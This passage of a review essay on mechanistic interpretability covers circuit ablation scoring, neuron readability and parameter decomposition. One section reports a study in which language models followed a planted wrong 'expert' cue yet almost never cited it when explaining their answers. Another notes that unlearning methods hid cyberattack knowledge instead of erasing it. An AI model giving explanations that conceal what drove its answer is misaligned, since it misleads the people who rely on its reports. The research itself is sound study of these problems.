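The weekday circle is a good test of the proposal by Lee and colleagues that each linearity claim should name its model, location, feature and data. The claim must also specify how the feature's values are written as numbers. If the claim fails, the failure counts only against that combination and any method whose justification depends on it.

On a perfect circle, the claim is true if those numbers are the cosine and sine of the day's angle, but false if the number is the day's position in the week, from 0 to 6, with an error tolerance of 10 percent of the variance. Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to linearity, but it meets their own definition when the feature has two coordinates. Their proposal is more useful for making the disagreement explicit than for deciding which side is right.

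Showing that a model has a representation is separate from showing that the model uses it. GPT-2, for example, represents the weekdays in a circle but cannot do weekday arithmetic, so the circle's existence is no evidence that the model uses it for that task.

A quantity can be linearly readable even if its representation is not a straight line. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear readout has an R² of 0.985, which satisfies the definition at a tolerance of 2 percent of the variance, although the representation is a curve. If the count lay along a single line, one direction would account for nearly all the variance of the average activations for each count, but it takes six dimensions to account for 95 percent.

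## Neurons and small circuits: how far computation is spread across parts

Probes, alignment maps and fitted curves describe how a layer stores a variable, but not how many parts of the network are needed to compute and use it. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of neurons, attention heads or dictionary latents that can produce a behaviour by itself. If they find one and can say what each part does, they usually consider the mechanism understood.

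### Scoring a circuit by ablation

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating, or disabling, parts of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use mean ablation, which fixes a part at its average value over a dataset. Their main task is subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", a language model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences.

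They measure m four times: in the intact model, with everything outside the circuit ablated, with only the circuit ablated, and with everything ablated. Two ratios summarize the results:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m intact − m with nothing working)

completeness = (m with everything but the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m intact − m with nothing working)

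A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the whole effect alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can produce none of it. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. If m is 4 in the intact model, 3.6 with only the circuit working and 0 with nothing working, faithfulness is 0.9.

The whole network would pass both tests, so researchers also want circuits to be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. A simple check is to remove one part at a time and see whether faithfulness falls. Wang and colleagues, who traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name, used a more careful version, in which a part counts as necessary if removing it changes the circuit's performance once some other parts have been removed.

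Mean ablation keeps whatever the sentences in the dataset have in common. A neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has about the same value in every agreement sentence, so fixing it at its average changes little, and the circuit can omit it. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "have" rather than "has", but not why it predicts a verb at all. Because both ratios use averages, a circuit can also reach a faithfulness of 1 by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

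### Redundant parts and backups

These scores can mislead when many parts share a computation or when one part can replace another. Let a be +1 or −1, equally often, so that every neuron in the following examples averages zero. Let m be a times the output, so that m is 1 when the output is right.

- In the **shared** network, a hundred neurons each hold a/100, and the output is their sum.
- In the **duplicate** network, two neurons each hold a, and the output is the sign of their sum, or 0 if the sum is 0.
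- In the **backup** network, a main neuron holds a, a second neuron computes a minus the main neuron's value, and the output is the sum of both. The second neuron is normally at 0, but it takes over if someone ablates the main one.

| Network and proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Drop in m from ablating one neuron of the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, ten neurons | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
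| Shared, all hundred neurons | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Duplicate, one neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate, both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, main neuron only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup, both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness and completeness correctly show that the shared network contains no small circuit. Minimality can give the wrong result, because each neuron adds 1 percent of the output no matter which others have been removed, so any threshold above 1 percent would reject all hundred neurons as unnecessary.

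In the duplicate network, removing one neuron at a time suggests that neither matters. Dropping one of them for that reason leaves a perfectly faithful circuit, but its completeness score goes from 0 to 1, the worst possible change. The version that Wang and colleagues used avoids this mistake by removing other parts first, since each neuron matters once the other is gone. But for each part of a 200-part circuit, there are 2^199 sets of other parts to remove first, so researchers can try only a few.

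The duplicate and backup networks get identical scores, although two neurons produce the answer in the duplicate network and only one normally does in the backup network. To tell them apart, a researcher can ablate one neuron while holding the other at its normal value. Ablating the main neuron this way reduces m from 1 to 0 in the backup network, whereas m stays at 1 in the duplicate network. An account of how the backup network normally gets its answer can leave the backup neuron out of the circuit, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know about it.

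Language models contain backups of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites work by Rushing and Nanda, who ablated attention heads and found that later components partly made up for the loss, though how much varied between inputs. An ablation score therefore measures a component's contribution minus what the rest of the network restores.

Animal experiments show that silencing a part can also make it look more essential than it is. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had affected singing by disturbing other regions downstream.

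Mice are a better model for testing redundancy. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half in 2016, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half at a time could not have shown.

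### Parts that matter for everything

A small set of components can also score well because the model needs them for almost any task. Eftekharizadeh (2026) examined this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain that answer.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that began by saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. Without the cue, the rate was about 22 percent. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models to explain their answers, three of the four tested attributed the answer to the cue at most 1.8 percent of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4 percent of the time. The models might still have used the cue internally while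 writing their explanations, without mentioning it.

Eftekharizadeh looked for such use in three ways and gave each its own control:

| Apparent evidence | Control |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Other components of the same kind, from the same layers and of similar general importance |
| Inserting activations from the answering step changes the explanation step | Activations that carry a different cue, or none |
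| A direction predicts which option the cue named | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

Each method produced promising results, but none passed its control in the three main models. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. A researcher using only the random-direction control would have accepted the result. The fourth model passed on one measure, although the real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts.

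Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the models could use it through components or encodings that the tests missed. A circuit's faithfulness needs to be compared with that of another set of components that is equally important in general. If the other set recovers just as much of the effect, the proposed circuit isn't specific to the behaviour.

### About two hundred neurons for verb agreement

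By the early 2020s, many researchers had concluded that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study, and they began building circuits from dictionary latents instead. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits needed these latents. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, and four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence. Each kind had 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs, and the sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

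Each neuron got a score for its estimated effect on the choice of verb:

score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × (sensitivity of m to that neuron)

The neurons with the highest scores formed the circuit. Arora and colleagues found that two choices strongly affected its size.

The first was where to look inside the MLP, the block of neurons in each layer. Earlier comparisons had used the block's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activations have a privileged basis, while the block's output does not. A variable in the output can lie along one direction and still be spread over many coordinates, as in code B.

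The other choice was how to estimate sensitivity. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity at several points between the two activations. When Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which makes one calculation on a simplified linear copy of the model, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionary latents. Those 200 came from the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with each neuron counted separately at every position in the sentence.

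The completeness score matters most here because sensitivity estimates can miss redundant neurons, since changing only one of two duplicates has no effect. If the circuit had left out many redundant neurons, they would have kept the verb correct when the circuit was ablated. The near-perfect score makes such omissions unlikely for this task, at least among MLP neurons. The 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the attention heads, which were not ablated, also carry information from the subject to the verb.

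Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step, in which the model is given a city and must name the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations. Neurons have a practical advantage over latents in this kind of work because they are the network's own parts, whereas a dictionary leaves an unexplained remainder. In the agreement experiments, the dictionary circuits could include this remainder as a part.

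However, a circuit can be small without its parts being readable. Two hundred neurons might control the verb even if nobody could say what any of them represents.

### A new look at tangled neurons

The case against neurons began with examples that seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the most influential ones. Cammarata helped find those examples and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

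Many of the examples came from InceptionV1, an early image model. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Cammarata now interprets the neuron as detecting a V shape common to both. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and thought later neurons recovered the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

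The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer, which had no more neurons, should have been hard to interpret too. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds of car.

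Cammarata also estimated how many neurons are readable in the language model Qwen3-32B. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately. About 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

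The 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that begin by detecting one pattern and add related ones during training. One detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron might reasonably call these patterns unrelated. Cammarata says the figure also depends on how many weak activations are counted, and warns against treating it as precise.

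Even if a network's neurons were readable, it could still have superposition in its residual stream, the running total that passes between layers. Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

### Testing sparsity, descriptions and predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) provides measurements to go with the essay, taken from the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this type of model, a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts.

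They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept only the most strongly active neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. They call this a modest effect. By the conversion used earlier for dictionaries, the increase would be like training the model with 56 percent of the compute. Weak activations therefore seem to matter somewhat, even if strong ones account for most of the model's performance.

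They then studied each neuron's role by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by asking whether the texts that activate it resemble each other. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes with different roles, and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered much more than the rest. The change of method is sensible because texts that look unrelated can activate a neuron for the same reason. But it also gives researchers more freedom to find a common role, so their descriptions need testing on new text.

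AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A model that had only the description could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
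- From the description, it could write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "places in Colorado" would do well against it even if the neuron responded only to Denver. The simulation is stronger evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The simulation and the sparsity result both concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

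### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons by their output. Each MLP neuron has one fixed output direction, w, and adds its activation times w to the residual stream. Even a neuron that fires in many different situations therefore adds only a positive or negative multiple of w.

To put a direction into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As Barez and colleagues explain, it estimates how a direction in the middle of a model influences the words the model can later produce. For a neuron in layer ℓ,

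word scores = W_U J_ℓ w

J_ℓ is the average effect that a small change in layer ℓ's activation has on the model's final activation, taken over many prompts and positions. W_U is the model's own map from this final activation to a score for each word.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like a typical neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

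This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns their outputs. The figure also depends on the lens. Barez and colleagues point out that the J-lens works mainly at the level of tokens, so it cannot separate two concepts that share a word, and the two Johns are arguably such a case. The lens is also linear and uses averages, so it could miss an effect that depends on how later neurons combine the signal. It works best in the middle layers, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 run from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth.

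Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers that take part in the same computation.

### Facts that are distributed but readable

Recalling a fact is the hardest case for the idea that a mechanism is a small set of parts. Recall usually takes a nonlinear step, since a model that classifies Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan as famous should not do the same for Babe Jordan. Researchers had also found signs that models spread this step over many neurons, and many took that as a reason to think those neurons would be unreadable.

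A small network can show what unreadable storage would look like. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes one that uses six neurons to recognize the full names of famous people. Each person has a code of three binary digits, which is enough for eight people. For each digit, one neuron covers the people who have a 1 there and another covers those who have a 0. A neuron computes

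ReLU(first name is in its group + last name is in its group − 1)

Each neuron is therefore active only if both names belong to its group. The network sums the activations of the six neurons, subtracts 2.5, and outputs "famous" if the result is above zero. For a real famous person, both names have the same code, so three neurons fire and the result is 0.5. "Peyton Ruth" combines names whose codes differ in one digit, so two neurons fire and the result is −0.5. The codes for "Babe" and "Jordan" differ in every digit, so no neuron fires and the result is −2.5.

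This arrangement is efficient, because twelve neurons would be enough for 64 people. But each neuron covers an arbitrary half of the names, and only the combination identifies a person. The network is also fragile, because if a researcher sets one neuron to zero, the scores for all four people it covers drop to −0.5 and the network no longer recognizes them.

Shone and Dunlap found nearly the opposite in a trained language model. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so recall was distributed in that sense, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap describe the model as recalling facts through several interpretable paths.

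Suppose, for example, that a model has to name the sport an athlete plays, and five neurons each add 1 to the score of "basketball", for a total of 5. One responds to the athlete's team, another to the league, and the others to teammates, a famous match and the athlete's shoes. The next most likely sport has a score of 2.5. Removing one or two of the neurons leaves "basketball" ahead, with 4 or 3, but removing three changes the answer. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, although a person could read all five and understand why the model gives that answer.

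How many neurons a researcher has to change before a fact fails is a separate question from whether each neuron means anything by itself. In the six-neuron network, changing one neuron is enough to break a fact, yet none of the neurons is readable. Breaking a fact in the language model usually takes changes to many neurons, but most of them are readable. A criterion that requires a small set of necessary parts would favour the six-neuron network, which is the wrong choice if the aim is an explanation that people can follow.

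The strength of the result depends on how surprising it is that the neurons were related to the fact. In a prompt about an athlete, many active neurons probably relate to sport, including some that play no part in recalling the answer. The natural comparison is with neurons that are equally active on the same prompt but can be removed without affecting recall of the fact, much like the matched components in Eftekharizadeh's study. "Related" is also a looser standard than the one applied to Tigges and colleagues' descriptions, which had to predict activations. A list of related concepts may explain why "basketball" is likely without explaining how the model avoids attributing Michael Jordan's career to Babe Jordan.

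A fact that a model can reach by several paths is also hard to remove. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested published models that had been through "unlearning", which is meant to erase hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Blocking only some of the paths would produce this result, but so could suppressing the answer at the last step.

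The same study tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results support the view that single neurons often do something specific, but they don't show that single neurons account for most of what a model does.

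### How far the neuron results reach

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

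| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, but did not ablate a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the proportion of active neurons kept was about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the proportion needed to 12 percent.

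Verb agreement takes 200 neurons while predicting one token takes up to 286,000, because the two numbers measure different things. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that make the difference between a singular and a plural verb, and left in place everything the sentences share. The larger number includes everything the model needs to predict ordinary text about as well as before. Someone who wants to explain one choice can hope for a short list of neurons, but a full account of even one prediction would be very long, however readable each neuron is.

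Part of the apparent clarity may also come from the router. Neurons in experts look selective when researchers test them only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

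Another objection concerns the text used to test explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test them on unusual inputs, such as patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A description should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. In Dorrell's tests, some dictionary latents changed their apparent meaning on new kinds of text, which gives some reason for concern. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron results hold for their unpublished architectures, although testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to transfer.

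*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model older than InceptionV1, the directions of greatest variance gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's account could explain this, since it attributes tangled neurons to older architectures. If so, how readable neurons are depends on the architecture, and researchers have to check it again for each new one.

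The essay drew sharp criticism in October 2026, according to Newsroom America. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the state of interpretability. Some of this criticism is compatible with the measurements, because most neurons could have a describable function while researchers still understand almost nothing about how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Cammarata agrees that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

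### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Researchers usually choose what kind of unit to look for first and, if they find some, tend to assume that the network is organized in those units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes treating this choice as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. The right unit may be a neuron, a direction, a circuit or a pattern over a whole layer, and it may differ between behaviours in the same network.

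The paper's main example is a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where some neurons respond selectively to one variable in a task. Rigotti and colleagues excluded these neurons from their analysis and could still decode the task variables from the rest. Anyone who had studied only the selective neurons would have missed that the others also carried the information. Decoding information from those other neurons doesn't show that the brain uses it there, however. In artificial networks too, a neuron's selectivity for one category is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that neuron. Single neurons can still be the right unit to study, because other researchers have found readable neurons and changed a model's behaviour in the expected way by manipulating them.

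The paper recommends testing the levels next to the one where a result appeared. If researchers find a selective neuron, they should check whether the behaviour survives without it. If they find a pattern over a whole layer, they should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. For verb agreement, the evidence favours an explanation based on a few hundred neurons. For facts, the explanation should be a set of alternative paths rather than a list of necessary neurons.

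Stability is another reason to consider a different level. Studies that the paper cites found that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training, and between smaller and larger models, while different components carry it out. A description of the algorithm's steps would then remain correct from one version of the model to the next, even though a list of neurons would not. Describing a circuit this way still requires deciding which components belong to it. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this is the main unsolved problem, though researchers often treat it as a technical detail. One of its proposals is to group components by their history, looking for parts that training strengthens or weakens together.

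## Criteria for the whole computation: weight components, description length and proof

A circuit made of neurons, attention heads or dictionary latents explains a network only if the network divides its computation among those parts. If it does not, researchers can look for parts that span several neurons and layers. They can also judge an explanation by its effect on the account of the whole network, for example by how much it shortens a description or a proof. Neither approach requires a variable to be represented by one neuron or one direction.

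### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ, and look for vectors of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a parameter component with an entry for every weight in the network, so one component can include weights from many neurons, heads and layers. If a hundred neurons each contribute a hundredth of a variable's value, one component can hold the relevant weights of all hundred. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact "the sky is blue" in neurons scattered over several layers. They expect a single direction in weight space to carry this fact, so that removing that direction changes the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

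A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, therefore trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss rewards using few components on any input. The method estimates from gradients how strongly each component affects the output, keeps only the top-ranked ones, and penalizes any difference between the reduced network's output and the original's.
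- The simplicity loss approximates the total rank of the weight matrices in the active components. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction.

Each loss excludes a trivial answer that the other two would allow. If the whole network is one component, that component matches the network's weights and each input needs only one component, but the component is not simple. If every weight is its own component, the components are simple and sum to the network's weights, but most inputs need nearly all of them. Without the faithfulness loss, simple components could reproduce the network's outputs while being unrelated to its weights.

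Braun and colleagues tried the method on three small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. One stores five features in two dimensions, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the method should find five components with one column each. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces, can find at most two because the matrix has rank two. The trained components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short.

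Another network computes y = x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used much the same neurons as the original network did for that function. The last network splits the 50 neurons between two layers. The components again matched the functions and spanned both layers, although more of them mixed two functions.

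The method needed too much memory for larger networks, because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Its results also depended heavily on how many components it kept, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real network.

### Removing the unused pieces at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory and which researchers can group afterwards. Small trained networks then predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ from input to input. The method multiplies the subcomponent by

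m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the method removes a random share of it. Training penalizes both high values of g and changes in the output, so a subcomponent can have low importance only where the network tolerates its partial removal, in random combinations with other removals.

The table shows how closely the two methods recovered the known columns in networks that store features in superposition. The first number is the average cosine similarity and the second is the length relative to the true column, so 1 is ideal for both.

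| Network | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |

The identity matrix in the last network passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. It has rank two, so it should yield two more subcomponents, and the stochastic method found exactly two. A sparse dictionary could describe the same step with more and more latents, each for a narrower set of inputs. Subcomponents, however, must add up to the actual weights, so adding more has no benefit.

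The two methods give different results for the network that computes 100 functions. Both found 100 pieces in the matrix that feeds its neurons. In the matrix that takes the neurons' output, the attribution-based method also found about 100 components, while the stochastic method found a single mechanism of rank 50 that is active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which to expect. They now think the attribution-based result came from a badly chosen number of active components. But when they set the penalty on importance too high, the stochastic method also split this matrix into roughly one piece per function. The network's output then became less accurate, which is a useful warning sign. Still, the "known answer" for this half of the network rests partly on the methods it was meant to test.

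### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Random removals test only typical combinations, so their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches the subcomponents it has marked as unimportant for the combination whose removal damages the output most.

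They use a fake decomposition to explain why researchers must be able to remove the unimportant components in any combination. For each input, it contains a component that gives the network's answer to that input and is marked as the only important one. A leftover component makes everything sum to the original weights. This collection reproduces the network's outputs, but it is a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the network. It fails the requirement because removing only some of the unimportant components leaves others that interfere with the answer. Under the same requirement, two components that cancel each other both count as important, since removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output.

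The method found about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. In separate runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does, kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew.

The clearest example of spread computation is in the attention heads. A head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from earlier tokens to set how much attention each earlier token gets. In one layer, several heads attended to recent tokens, one of them especially to the token just before. A single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent, both with weights in every head, largely accounted for this. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to the recent past in all the heads that had shown it clearly,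 so a researcher who treated each head as a unit would have described the same mechanism several times.

The decomposition is much less accurate than these examples suggest. With only the important subcomponents, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

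Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. An adversary can combine many tiny effects from circuits the network barely uses, so descriptions that most people would accept would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled rule for how much robustness to demand, but they suggest that it should cover the removals researchers would want to make.

Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expects the method to have trouble separating many circuits in a layer if they all operate on every token. A single mechanism that is nearly always active is less of a problem, since the method did isolate the query and key subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens, which were important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens.

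As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between making the intended change and avoiding side effects. They had picked the task because only a few subcomponents seemed to handle it.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

Using few weights on each input does not guarantee a short account of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and know of no general way to say how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define the target itself. They use the minimum description length principle, which ranks explanations by

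total bits = bits for the explanation + bits to correct its errors

Voita and Titov applied the same principle to a single probe, but here it applies to the whole network. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues replace the sum with a constraint and choose the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a stated limit.

Nobody can measure the length of an explanation in a person's head, so Gauderis and colleagues bound it by two other quantities. Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe a diagram of the network, including its wires and the contents of its boxes. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to put those contents into human terms.

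The worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Its description length counts 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix from all features to all four scores | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A bottleneck on half the features that feeds both the animal and colour parts | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
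| The same bottleneck, feeding only the animal part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description drops a connection that the colour part never needed, which separates the two computations. Gauderis and colleagues accept such a change if it meets their parsimony criterion:

L_rep(old) − L_rep(new) ≥ L_int(new) − L_int(old)

The bits saved on the diagram must at least equal any extra bits needed to interpret it. The last step in the table saves 80 bits, so it is worth making unless the new parts take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the two parts does not make them harder to interpret, but they do not measure the bits needed for interpretation.

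The result depends partly on how many bits are assigned to each parameter, box and wire. The third description has fewer of all three than the second, so it is shorter whatever those numbers are. Its advantage over the single matrix does depend on them. If each box or wire took 80 bits, the single matrix would take 2,288 bits and the third description 2,320.

Because the classifier is linear, the bottleneck and the animal part multiply out to one matrix with 64 entries. The resulting description has two boxes, five wires and 128 parameters, and at 1,136 bits it is shorter than any in the table. But it omits the bottleneck, which is a real step in the original network, so the shortest description of what a network computes can leave out how the network computes it.

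Whether this matters depends on where researchers apply the error limit. If each original part has to match its replacement, the description preserves the network's steps but can't capture a regularity that spans several parts. The description can cover computation spread over many layers if only the final output has to match, but then its pieces need not correspond to anything in the original. Gauderis and colleagues place existing methods on a range between these two options and do not claim that one choice suits every purpose.

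The error limit and the bit count together exclude trivial explanations. A box labelled "a mathematical function" is short, but it fails the error limit because nobody could reconstruct the network's behaviour from it. The bit count excludes a copy of all the weights, which is accurate but as long as the network.

A computation spread over many neurons can still have a short description if it is regular. For example, if a hundred neurons each add a hundredth of a value, a code that can express "use this weight a hundred times" needs little more than one 8-bit number, while a code that describes every weight separately needs 800 bits. Gauderis and colleagues show that a diagram with a shorter description is guaranteed to give a better explanation if the code ranks diagrams by how easily people can interpret them. This is true almost by definition, and the difficulty becomes choosing such a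 code. They acknowledge that the code in their example lacks this property.

### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

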